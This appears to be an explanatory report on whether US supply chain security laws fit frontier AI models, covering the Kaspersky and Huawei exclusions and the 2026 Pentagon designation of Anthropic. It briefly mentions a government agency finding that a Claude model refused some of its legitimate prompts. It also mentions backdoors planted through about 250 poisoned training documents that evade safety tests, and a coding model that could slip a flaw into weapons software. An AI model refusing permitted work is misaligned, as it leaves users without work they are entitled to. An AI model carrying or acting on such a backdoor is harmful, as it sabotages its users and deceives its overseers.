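# Are supply chain security laws suited to governing the risks of frontier AI models?

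## What are supply chain security laws, and what problem were they written for?

Supply chain security laws let a government exclude a supplier or a product because someone might use it to spy on, sabotage or disrupt the systems that contain it. The United States has several, which Congress and federal agencies developed mainly to deal with foreign telecom equipment and security software. They were concerned that a foreign intelligence service would secretly use a trusted product to get into those systems. In 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) used two of these laws against Anthropic, an American company that develops the Claude AI models and had openly refused to allow two uses of its model.

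How well supply chain security laws suit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, depends a good deal on what the laws' drafters assumed. Most of those assumptions can be seen in two cases, one about Russian antivirus software and the other about Chinese network equipment.

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab is a Moscow-based cybersecurity company. By its own account, it was among the top four cybersecurity vendors and had disrupted attacks by hackers of many nationalities, including Russian speakers. US federal agencies used its antivirus software, and in the spring of 2017 members of Congress began to ask whether they should. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) recounts a hearing at which six heads of intelligence agencies told Senator Marco Rubio that they would not install Kaspersky software on their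 own computers.

That September the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky products. The order, *BOD 17-01* from the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave them 30 days to find Kaspersky-branded products, 60 to plan the removal and 90 to begin it. It did not cover national security systems or Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. The second exclusion left a gap, since a buyer often cannot tell whose code a product contains.

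Jeanette Manfra, a department official, gave Congress the reasons: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help, and antivirus software has broad access to any machine it protects. None of these is a charge that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. Another witness testified that Russia could get into federal computers through Kaspersky without the company's willing involvement. Kaspersky Lab (2017) denied having inappropriate ties with any government, and later pointed out in its complaint that department officials had testified that they had no conclusive evidence it had ever facilitated a breach, but the government's case did not depend on such evidence.

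Congress then went further than the department. From October 2018, section 1634 of the defence act for fiscal year 2018 barred every federal agency from using any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". Kaspersky sued, arguing that the ban violated the Constitution's prohibition on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named party without trial.

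Kaspersky lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in November 2018. The judges mainly asked whether the burden on the company was so disproportionate to the section's stated purpose that the purpose must be a pretext. Kaspersky proposed milder alternatives: a ban with an expiry date, a ban that would lapse if the company left Russia, or the ordinary procedure for debarring federal contractors. But the court observed that debarment stops only future contracts, so it would have left the installed software in place. Judge Tatel concluded that the section was "prophylactic, not punitive", and that Congress could act on a threat before it caused provable harm.

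Kaspersky argued that many cybersecurity companies do business in Russia, and that a law aimed at the real danger would have covered them all. The court replied that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's Russian ties as different in degree and kind, and could deal with the most urgent case first. The court also relied on the ban being narrow, since it stopped only the government from buying Kaspersky's products. It treated the hearing records as evidence of what Congress had heard, without deciding whether any of it was true. The ruling therefore gives Congress wide room to act on a reasonable fear. It is a much weaker guide to what an official can do under an existing statute, because the official must also satisfy that statute's terms.

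In June 2024 the Commerce Department widened the ban on Kaspersky's security software to the whole American market. It used its ICTS rules, which let it ban private as well as public transactions in information and communications technology tied to a foreign adversary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), describes the ban as the first action of its kind. The process took nearly three years. The Justice Department referred the matter in August 2021, and Commerce sent a subpoena in May 2022 and a proposed ban in October 2023, then considered the company's written reply. Kaspersky could not sign new customers after July 20, 2024, or send updates to existing ones after September 29. People could legally keep using the software, but it would no longer be updated to detect new viruses.

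Commerce explained its reasoning in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). Russian law requires Kaspersky to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which Kaspersky did not dispute. Its software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can therefore reach everything on the machine. Its engineers in Russia and elsewhere write the code and the updates. Russia could therefore use the company to read files or plant malware. It could also do harm without malicious code, by having Kaspersky tell a hacker which machines had which weaknesses or withhold from one customer's network the update that would have caught a particular virus.

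Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations, but the Commerce Department answered that people in Russia would still have access to the systems. The company pointed to its internal data policies, which its own leaders could rewrite at will. It also proposed technical safeguards, but none dealt with the possibility that it would deliberately withhold an update, which was a major reason Commerce rejected its offers. Commerce considered the software's effectiveness against viruses irrelevant. The department still let Kaspersky sell purely informational training and threat reports, because its objection was to the combination of Russian control and code running on American machines, not to Russian ownership alone.

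### Huawei, ZTE and the price of removal

Huawei and ZTE make the equipment that carries phone and internet traffic, so the Chinese case was always going to be larger and more expensive. Congress began with the government's own purchasing, in section 889 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. The Department of Defense names five Chinese manufacturers whose equipment is covered: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The federal procurement page *Section 889 Policies* describes the section's two parts. Part A, in force since August 2019, stops agencies from buying any system in which covered equipment is a substantial or essential component, or critical technology. Part B, which took effect a year later, stops agencies from contracting with a company that itself uses such systems.

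Part B is the more aggressive half because, as written, it applies whether or not the contractor uses the equipment in its work for the government. Unless an exception or waiver applies, a company that wants federal contracts must remove the equipment from its own networks, including those that carry no federal data.

Under a 2019 statute, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment and services judged to pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Morrison Foerster's law firm guide *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that national security agencies make this judgement and the FCC must carry it out. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone may import or sell them, and equipment on the list cannot get it. FCC (2026) dates the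 entries for Huawei and ZTE to March 2021 and the first entry for Kaspersky to March 2022.

Banning companies by name left gaps. Older Huawei and ZTE models that already had authorization stayed on sale until a June 2026 rule banned their import as well, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Devices from unlisted companies could contain chips from listed ones until October 13, 2026. In *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, Smalley (2026) reports the first use of the new rule on components, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter built around chips from a Huawei subsidiary.

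*The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list has also expanded from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign-produced technology. The commission added foreign-made drones in December 2025, routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July 2026. It describes such equipment as "identified by place of production, not by entity". Broad categories have been hard to get right. The commission had to remove some drones within two weeks of adding them, and it later removed toy drones too. A manufacturer seeking an exemption must now submit a plan for making its product in the United States, which has more to do with industrial policy than with spying. The rules for ordinary hardware already depend less on the founding idea that a particular company answers to a particular hostile government.

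Congress promised to reimburse carriers for replacing equipment they had already installed, and in 2020 it set aside $1.9 billion. The carriers' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, so the FCC could fund only about 39.5% of approved costs (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*, 2026). Congress did not authorize a loan for the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. The FCC borrowed the money in March 2025 and repaid it in September 2026 with proceeds from a spectrum auction.

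Money was the largest obstacle, but the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) also mentions shortages of parts and labour, and the weather. The carriers were small, with two million customers or fewer when they applied, and most had until May 8, 2026 to finish. By mid-June, more than five years after the FCC listed Huawei and ZTE, carriers had certified the removal as complete in 53 of 126 projects. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) puts the figure at 13 for the previous December. Most of the unfinished projects got extensions.

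### What exclusion takes for granted

The arguments for removing a virus scanner and a mobile phone mast are much the same, though the products are very different. These arguments depend on conditions that both products happened to meet.

A foreign state could give the supplier orders. Kaspersky was subject to Russia's law on assisting the FSB. Under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", in the translation quoted in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Such an obligation makes the supplier's character nearly irrelevant. A request from the FSB, for example, would have bound Kaspersky's managers however honest they were.

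The product also had privileged access to its customers' data. Antivirus software can read every file on a computer, and network equipment carries all of its users' traffic. A hostile government gains very little from leverage over a supplier whose product lacks such access, such as a maker of office chairs.

Testing could not rule out the risk. Commerce worried that Kaspersky's engineers might design weaknesses into the source code, and even if an inspection found none, a later update could add them. Network equipment raises the same concern because its manufacturer also updates its software over the years. If officials could have tested the products and certified them safe, they would have had a less drastic remedy than a ban.

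Customers could also buy substitutes. The Commerce Department urged Kaspersky's customers to switch vendors and gave them a little over three months, which is reasonable for antivirus software because many companies make it. Replacing network equipment was far more difficult and expensive, but it was possible with enough money and time. Other manufacturers made equipment that did the same job, and the FCC could publish a catalogue of expected replacement costs.

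Together, these conditions make exclusion a fairly natural response. The buyer can't rely on the supplier's promises against the supplier's own government, and no inspection can clear the product, so the buyer replaces it. Tatel called the Kaspersky ban a rather conventional response to a security risk, which was to remove the risk. This reasoning excludes suppliers for what they might be made to do, including some that would never have done it. Defenders of the laws accept this because the alternative is to wait for a breach. It is harder to say how far the argument holds when one of the conditions is missing, and neither case required an answer.

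### How a frontier model is made and delivered

An AI model runs on computers like other software, but nobody writes it line by line. Developers begin with pretraining. They feed a neural network an enormous amount of text, usually with images and computer code, and have it repeatedly predict what comes next, using many thousands of specialised chips. After each error, the training program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A large model has many billions of weights, which hold everything it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

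A freshly pretrained model continues text and is not much use as an assistant, so the developer changes its behaviour with further training, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, take a certain tone and decline certain requests. Anyone else with access to the weights can fine-tune it again, for example to make it better at law or to remove its refusals. Each round produces a new model descended from the old one, and there are many such descendants. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, held over 2.5 million models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

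The finished model reaches customers in roughly two ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the customer's software sends requests over the internet through a programming interface (API). Each request sends data outside the customer's control, up to 100,000 words at a time for one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Fedasiuk. The customer can instead run a copy of the model on machines it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with no connection to its maker. A developer that keeps its weights private may still install them on a customer's systems under contract. Many organisations use both hosted models and local copies.

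Under either arrangement, the buyer sees rather little. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and an Oxford research centre, reports that 78% of participants in its workshop had only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The workshop's survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, too few to make the percentage reliable, but the complaint is common. Access to the weights helps less than a buyer might expect, because a model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it, and can still pass the standard safety tests. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute in which 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights.

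Training leaves a model with embedded values, which are the preferences, refusals and slants that show in what it will do and how it answers. Some are deliberate, such as a refusal to help make a weapon, but the developer may never have noticed others. These values are in the weights, so any copy of the weights includes them. People often confuse embedded values with a usage policy, which is a set of contract terms about what the customer may not use the model for. The parties can renegotiate a usage policy without changing the model.

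A model also has a provenance, meaning the models, data and developers it came from, and this is often poorly documented. An American company may sell under its own name a Chinese open-weight model that developers it doesn't know have fine-tuned twice, with little documentation of either round. The Commerce Department faced a simpler version of this problem with Kaspersky, whose code other companies sold under their own brands, and it wrote its 2024 ban to cover those products too.

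Finally, how a model is delivered determines vendor-side control, which is the vendor's ability to change the model's behaviour or availability once the customer has it. A vendor that hosts the model can replace it overnight, add a filter, or cut off an account. A vendor can do none of these things if the customer holds the weights on a disconnected machine, although the customer may still need that vendor for the next version.

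## How do the exclusion powers work, step by step?

The US government has four main powers to exclude a technology supplier it distrusts. The Pentagon can keep the supplier out of national security systems under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The head of any executive agency can keep it out of that agency's purchases under section 4713 of title 41. An interagency council can recommend an exclusion order covering many agencies. The Commerce Department can use its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules to stop sales to private customers as well.

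Congress itself chose to bar Kaspersky and Huawei from federal purchasing, but these four powers let officials choose which companies to exclude. The wording of the powers sets the main limits on those officials: what they must find, whom they must notify and which transactions they may act on.

An agency can usually stop buying a product it dislikes without the purchasing powers, by letting the contract lapse and choosing another vendor. The powers are for harder cases. They let an agency set aside the ordinary rules of open competition, exclude a supplier that works only as a subcontractor, and sometimes keep its reasons secret.

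### Section 3252

In 2010 Congress worried that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through the products it bought. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traces this history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Congress first enacted the exclusion power as section 806 of the defence act for fiscal year 2011. Some press accounts date it to 2018, probably because Congress added it to the US Code in August of that year. It got its present section number later.

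The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* gives the exclusion power to the Secretary of Defense and the Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The official first consults "procurement or other relevant officials". The official then makes two written findings, which may be classified: that national security requires the exclusion as a way to reduce supply chain risk, and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. The official may act only after sending Congress a summary of the risk assessment and of the less intrusive measures considered.

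The first step used to be much harder. Until December 2024, the official needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer stating that a system faced a "significant" supply chain risk. They had to base it on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress replaced these requirements with the duty to consult. Judge Lin points out that the Pentagon's regulations still call for the intelligence assessment, but a regulation is easier for the Pentagon to change than a statute.

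Section 3252 gives the supplier no advance notice or chance to reply. According to Lin, this is presumably because Congress expected most targets to be foreign adversaries, who have no right to due process under the American constitution. The official can also withhold the reasons for an exclusion after finding in writing that disclosing them would pose a greater risk to national security than withholding them. In that case, the supplier cannot file a bid protest, the usual complaint of a company shut out of a contract, and the official must alert other agencies that may face the same risk, so an exclusion can spread without any public announcement. If the official does not withhold the reasons, the supplier can sue in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions.

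The power covers only national security systems and the information technology that goes into them. Just Security's *What Hegseth's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean*, an analysis from an online law journal, lists these as systems used for intelligence, making and breaking codes, commanding forces, weapons, and work critical to a military or intelligence mission. The definition excludes payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems. The military could therefore bar a company from its targeting network and still use that company's software in a human resources office.

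Even within national security systems, the official can act in only three ways. The official can exclude a source that fails a qualification standard set to reduce supply chain risk, exclude one that scores too low when supply chain risk is a factor in judging bids, or keep a source out of subcontracts by refusing consent or telling the contractor to leave it out. DFARS's *Applicability*, part of the Pentagon's procurement regulations, limits the power to purchases whose specifications, evaluation factors or contract terms already address supply chain risk. The designation applies to the supplier rather than to one product. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Pentagon's notice in the Anthropic case covered all of the company's products and services that met the definition, not just Claude.

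### Section 4713

Eight years after section 806, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which gave agencies across the government a similar power and set up the interagency council. The U.S. Code sets out the agencies' power in section 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. That section covers far more products than section 3252 does and requires the official to go through more steps.

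The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer start the process with a joint recommendation stating that a purchase carries a significant supply chain risk. The agency then notifies the supplier and explains the basis for the recommendation as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow. The supplier has 30 days to send information and arguments against the recommendation, and the agency keeps the notice confidential in the meantime.

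After considering the reply and consulting the agency's chief information security officer, the agency head makes a written determination. The agency head must make the same two findings as under section 3252, on necessity and on less intrusive measures, and specify whether the determination covers one purchase or a class of purchases. Congress receives a notice with the recommendation, a summary of any risk assessment and an account of the less intrusive measures. The agency head must review each determination every year. The power expires at the end of 2033.

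Section 4713 covers information technology, "including cloud computing services of all types", and telecom equipment and services. It also covers any hardware, software or service with information technology embedded in it. This includes an AI model, whether the customer uses it over the internet or runs its own copy. The agency head can take the same three actions as under section 3252, and can also find that the supplier is not a "responsible source", the procurement term for a company fit to receive a federal contract. But an agency may not act "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership" and needs a further reason, such as a law that lets a foreign government give the company orders.

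An agency head can postpone the supplier's 30 days to reply by determining that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency head may then make the determination before notifying the supplier, and has 60 days to act on it. The agency must notify Congress within seven days of acting. As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, it must also notify the supplier, promptly consider the reply and change the determination if the reply warrants it. Because the agency may postpone only the notices to the supplier and Congress, and not the written findings on necessity and less intrusive measures, officials must consider milder options even in an emergency.

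Section 4713 does not define "urgent". In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, listed the term's meaning among the "novel and difficult" questions in Anthropic's challenge (order reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). If "urgent" means only "important", the exception could cover any serious threat to national security, leaving the rule with little effect. The exception stays narrow if "urgent" depends on the harm that a 30-day delay would cause.

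Only the D.C. Circuit can review these decisions. Under the U.S. Code's provision on judicial review, the supplier has 60 days from notification to file a petition. The judges must overturn an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's authority, procedurally improper or without substantial support in the record. The supplier sees only the unclassified, unprivileged part of the record. The judges also see the classified evidence and can uphold the exclusion based on it.

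### The two definitions compared

Both statutes define "supply chain risk" as the risk that someone will interfere with a product at some point in its life, in order to spy on it or stop it working properly. The definitions share a structure, but the wording of almost every part differs.

The person who might interfere is "an adversary" under section 3252 and "any person" under section 4713. Neither section defines these terms. Pentagon instructions from 2012, which Judge Lin cites, described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Neither section's definition of supply chain risk requires this person to be the supplier. The adversary might be a foreign intelligence service that only uses the supplier to gain access.

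Sections 3252 and 4713 then each list what the person might do. Both lists begin with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Section 4713 adds "extract data", so it covers a product that works perfectly but copies its users' files. Each list ends with a catch-all: "otherwise subvert" in section 3252 and "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713. To subvert a system is to undermine it, whereas manipulating it can be as harmful but can also mean handling it skillfully with no hostile purpose. "Maliciously" comes before only one item in each list, which leaves room to argue about whether the other acts also require a bad motive.

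Both definitions cover a product's design, manufacture, distribution, installation, operation and maintenance, and section 4713 adds disposal and retirement. Under section 3252, the aim or effect of the interference must also be to "surveil, deny, disrupt" or "otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation. Section 4713 replaces "otherwise degrade" with "otherwise manipulate" and also covers information that the product stores or transmits. Degrading a system means making it worse, but manipulating it only requires making it behave differently from how its owner wants.

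For an AI model, the verb in the statute can decide the case. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has changed how it operates, openly and perhaps for good reasons. "Manipulate" fits that change much more easily than "subvert" does. In 2026 the Pentagon lost under section 3252 before Judge Lin but won under section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). However, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the second case.

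### Less intrusive measures

The two sections require nearly identical findings that less intrusive measures are not "reasonably available to reduce such supply chain risk". Read literally, this is quite demanding, because a milder measure only has to reduce the risk. If an agency could reduce the risk substantially by testing each new version before installing it, or by keeping the product off its most sensitive networks, an official would struggle to find that nothing milder was available.

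The word "reasonably" works in the official's favour, because it leaves room for cost, delay and doubts about whether the measure would work. Neither section lists the measures an official has to consider, either. The official must explain to Congress why the alternatives fell short, which at least forces somebody to write the alternatives down. (Judge Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record on Anthropic about which ones it had considered.)

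A supplier given advance notice and 30 days to reply can also propose an alternative to exclusion, such as an inspection, a separate version of the product or a change of staff, and the agency head has to consider it. Section 3252 doesn't require advance notice, so the official may never hear of a workable alternative that only the supplier knows about.

### The council's orders

FASCSA's second power belongs to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body chaired by an official from the White House budget office. The council makes recommendations to cabinet-level officials, who decide whether to act on them. The U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities* requires each recommendation to identify the supplier or product, summarise any risk assessment and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Where practicable, the council also describes what the supplier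 could do to get the recommendation withdrawn. The supplier then has 30 days to respond, and the procedure has no exception for urgent cases.

Three officials can turn a recommendation into an order, each for a different part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies. The Secretary of Defense covers the Pentagon and most national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies and the systems that handle their most closely held information. If orders from all three together exclude a supplier from the whole government, the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, helps remove the supplier from government-wide contracts.

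The orders either stop agencies from buying products (exclusion) or require them to remove products they already have (removal). Section 4713 lists only actions that concern accepting or refusing a source, not removal. But in practice, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) interprets the D.C. Circuit's ruling on section 4713 as letting the Pentagon continue to enforce its directive to remove Anthropic's products.

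Otherwise the council's orders resemble section 4713 determinations. They use the same definition of supply chain risk, including the words "any person" and "manipulate". Foreign ownership alone is not enough to justify an order, officials must review each order every year, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge. The main additional safeguard is that several agencies must agree before anyone can issue an order. This would be the slowest of the purchasing powers for a secretary to use in a dispute with one supplier.

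### The ICTS rules

The Commerce Department's power comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in May 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. Because the power rests on that statute rather than on procurement law, it can apply to a sale between two private parties.

The Secretary of Commerce must establish two things. The first is that someone subject to a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology. The rules list the adversaries, which include China and Russia. The second is that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or subversion, an undue risk of catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an otherwise unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

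The department consults other agencies and issues an initial determination. The company then has 30 days to contest it or propose safeguards. The final decision can be a ban, permission, or permission with conditions. Kaspersky went through this procedure between 2021 and 2024, and the department rejected the safeguards Kaspersky offered. A company can challenge the final decision through an ordinary suit in a federal district court.

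The ICTS rules therefore have the widest reach of the four powers, but the narrowest range of targets, because a target must have a tie to a foreign adversary. Commerce could use them against a Chinese developer whose model American companies rent over the internet, but not against an American developer with no such tie, even if that developer were in a dispute with the Pentagon.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | FASCSA council orders | ICTS rules |
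|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Head of the agency | Homeland Security, Defense or intelligence chief, on the council's recommendation | Secretary of Commerce |
| **Whose conduct is the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" | "Any person" | A person tied to a listed foreign adversary |
| **Products** | Information technology for national security systems | Almost all information technology, including cloud services | Same as section 4713 | Information and communications technology in the US |
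| **Written findings** | Exclusion is necessary; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Same two findings, plus the scope | Basis for the order, and why milder measures fall short | Foreign adversary tie; undue or unacceptable risk |
| **Notice to supplier** | None required in advance | 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases | 30 days to reply | 30 days to reply to a proposed ban |
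| **Court** | Federal district court; no bid protest if the official withholds the reasons | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days | Federal district court |
| **Reach** | Pentagon contracts and subcontracts for those systems | One agency's contracts and subcontracts | Purchases and installed products at the agencies covered | Private and public transactions |

### Two suppliers the drafters had in mind

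Suppose a contractor wants to put a Chinese company's routers into an Army command network, which is a national security system. The adversary is the Chinese state, which can order the company to help its intelligence services. The state might hide a function in a software update that lets it read or cut off the Army's traffic. Inspecting the routers on delivery would not catch a function added by a later update, so the Secretary of the Army could plausibly find that no milder measure was available. The Secretary can then tell the contractor to exclude the company, without having to notify the company first.

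The Army could not use section 3252 to keep the same routers out of its payroll office, and the Department of Agriculture could not use it at all. Both could use section 4713 after the company had been given 30 days to respond, though the Army would have to act through the Secretary of Defense. The determination could not rest on Chinese ownership alone, but China's intelligence law and the router's position in the network would provide the additional grounds. Neither section would keep the router out of American homes, so the government would need to use the ICTS rules or the FCC's Covered List to do that.

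A Russian antivirus firm that sells to the Treasury is an equally easy case. Its software reads every file on a machine, so "extract data" accurately describes the danger. The firm might use its 30 days to offer source code inspections and a data centre in the United States. The Treasury would reply, as Commerce did to Kaspersky, that people in Russia would still write the updates. A section 4713 determination would stop new contracts. The Secretary of Homeland Security would need a removal order from the council process to clear the software off machines across the civilian government, and private customers would again be a matter for Commerce.

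In both cases, the two definitions give the same result. A hostile intelligence service is both an "adversary" and a "person", and spying through a router both subverts and manipulates it. The differences in wording hardly mattered for the suppliers Congress was worried about, but they do matter for a supplier that no foreign government controls and whose disputed conduct is in the open.

### What a designation leaves alone

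After a designation under section 3252 or section 4713, companies, private individuals and agencies outside the determination can still legally buy the product. Federal contractors can also keep some dealings with the supplier. Just Security calls section 3252 "a procurement authority, not a sanctions authority", and notes that a defence contractor may still run the supplier's software on its own office computers, use it on commercial work or invest in the company.

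The same is broadly true of section 4713. The D.C. Circuit describes actions under that section as barring an agency's contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for that agency. Congress went further in Part B of section 889, which covers contractors' own use of Chinese equipment. Neither section 4713 nor the section discussed before it has a similar provision.

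In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded in Judge Lin's court that this ban had no basis in statute. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* collects their earlier statements on the scope of the section 3252 designation. They said it applied only where Anthropic was formally a subcontractor on the Pentagon work in question. Contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The lawyers said the Pentagon would need some other authority to forbid that.

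This last concession leaves a sizeable gap if the concern is sabotage. A model that writes the code for a weapons system could plant a flaw in the system without being part of it. Section 3252 was designed to control what goes into a system, and it mostly doesn't cover the tools engineers use to build one.

### How often officials had used the powers

Few uses of these powers were publicly known before 2026. Lawfare, another online law journal, describes the authority behind the Anthropic designation as "rarely used", and Just Security found no public record that the Pentagon had ever designated a company under section 3252. Willkie's law firm guide *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) says the Pentagon had used the section against Kaspersky and Huawei, but this is probably a mistake, because the known federal bans on those companies rest on other laws. A secret designation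 is possible, since the Pentagon does not have to disclose its designations.

The first public order under FASCSA was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The Director of National Intelligence issued it nearly seven years after Congress passed the act. It excludes Acronis and its affiliates from purchases by the intelligence agencies and requires those agencies to remove the companies' products from their systems.

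The order became public on September 15, 2025, according to the law firm alert *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*, or on September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Morgan Lewis adds that the order took effect on July 11 and has no end date. It had therefore been in force for about two months before most contractors could have known of it. Contractors must check the government's website for new orders at least every three months. An order stops the agencies it covers from signing new contracts and from extending or renewing existing ones, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

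The National Law Review notes that the published order gives no reason for excluding Acronis. FASCSA entitles only the company to an explanation, and only as far as national security allows. The only public precedent therefore shows that the exclusion process works, but reveals almost nothing about what officials consider a supply chain risk.

Section 4713 had left even less of a record. More than seven years after Congress enacted it, the D.C. Circuit was still treating the meaning of the section's central term as a new question.

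## What happened when the Pentagon used these powers against Anthropic?

Anthropic had supplied the American military for about two years when the Pentagon called it a supply chain risk. Judge Lin gives the fullest account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into its work.

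Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might choose a target and launch a strike on its own. Officials granted the clearance and signed the agreement with both prohibitions in place, and Lin found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

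The one notable complaint from elsewhere in the government had come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly.

### The contract dispute

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

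Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a user who used it on Americans' data might collect more than intended. He also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, so "lawful" was a weak limit. Anthropic also believed that giving up the two prohibitions would contradict its values and founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

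The Pentagon held that the law and the elected government should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. Defense Secretary Hegseth made this department policy on January 9, 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That order was incompatible with Anthropic's two prohibitions, whatever Michael and Amodei might have agreed to.

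The argument also became public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The government does not dispute the account of the meeting by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively,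 he might force it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a product that endangers the military is not one the military should need to compel a company to supply.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

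### The February 27 posts

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to dictate how the military fights, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out.

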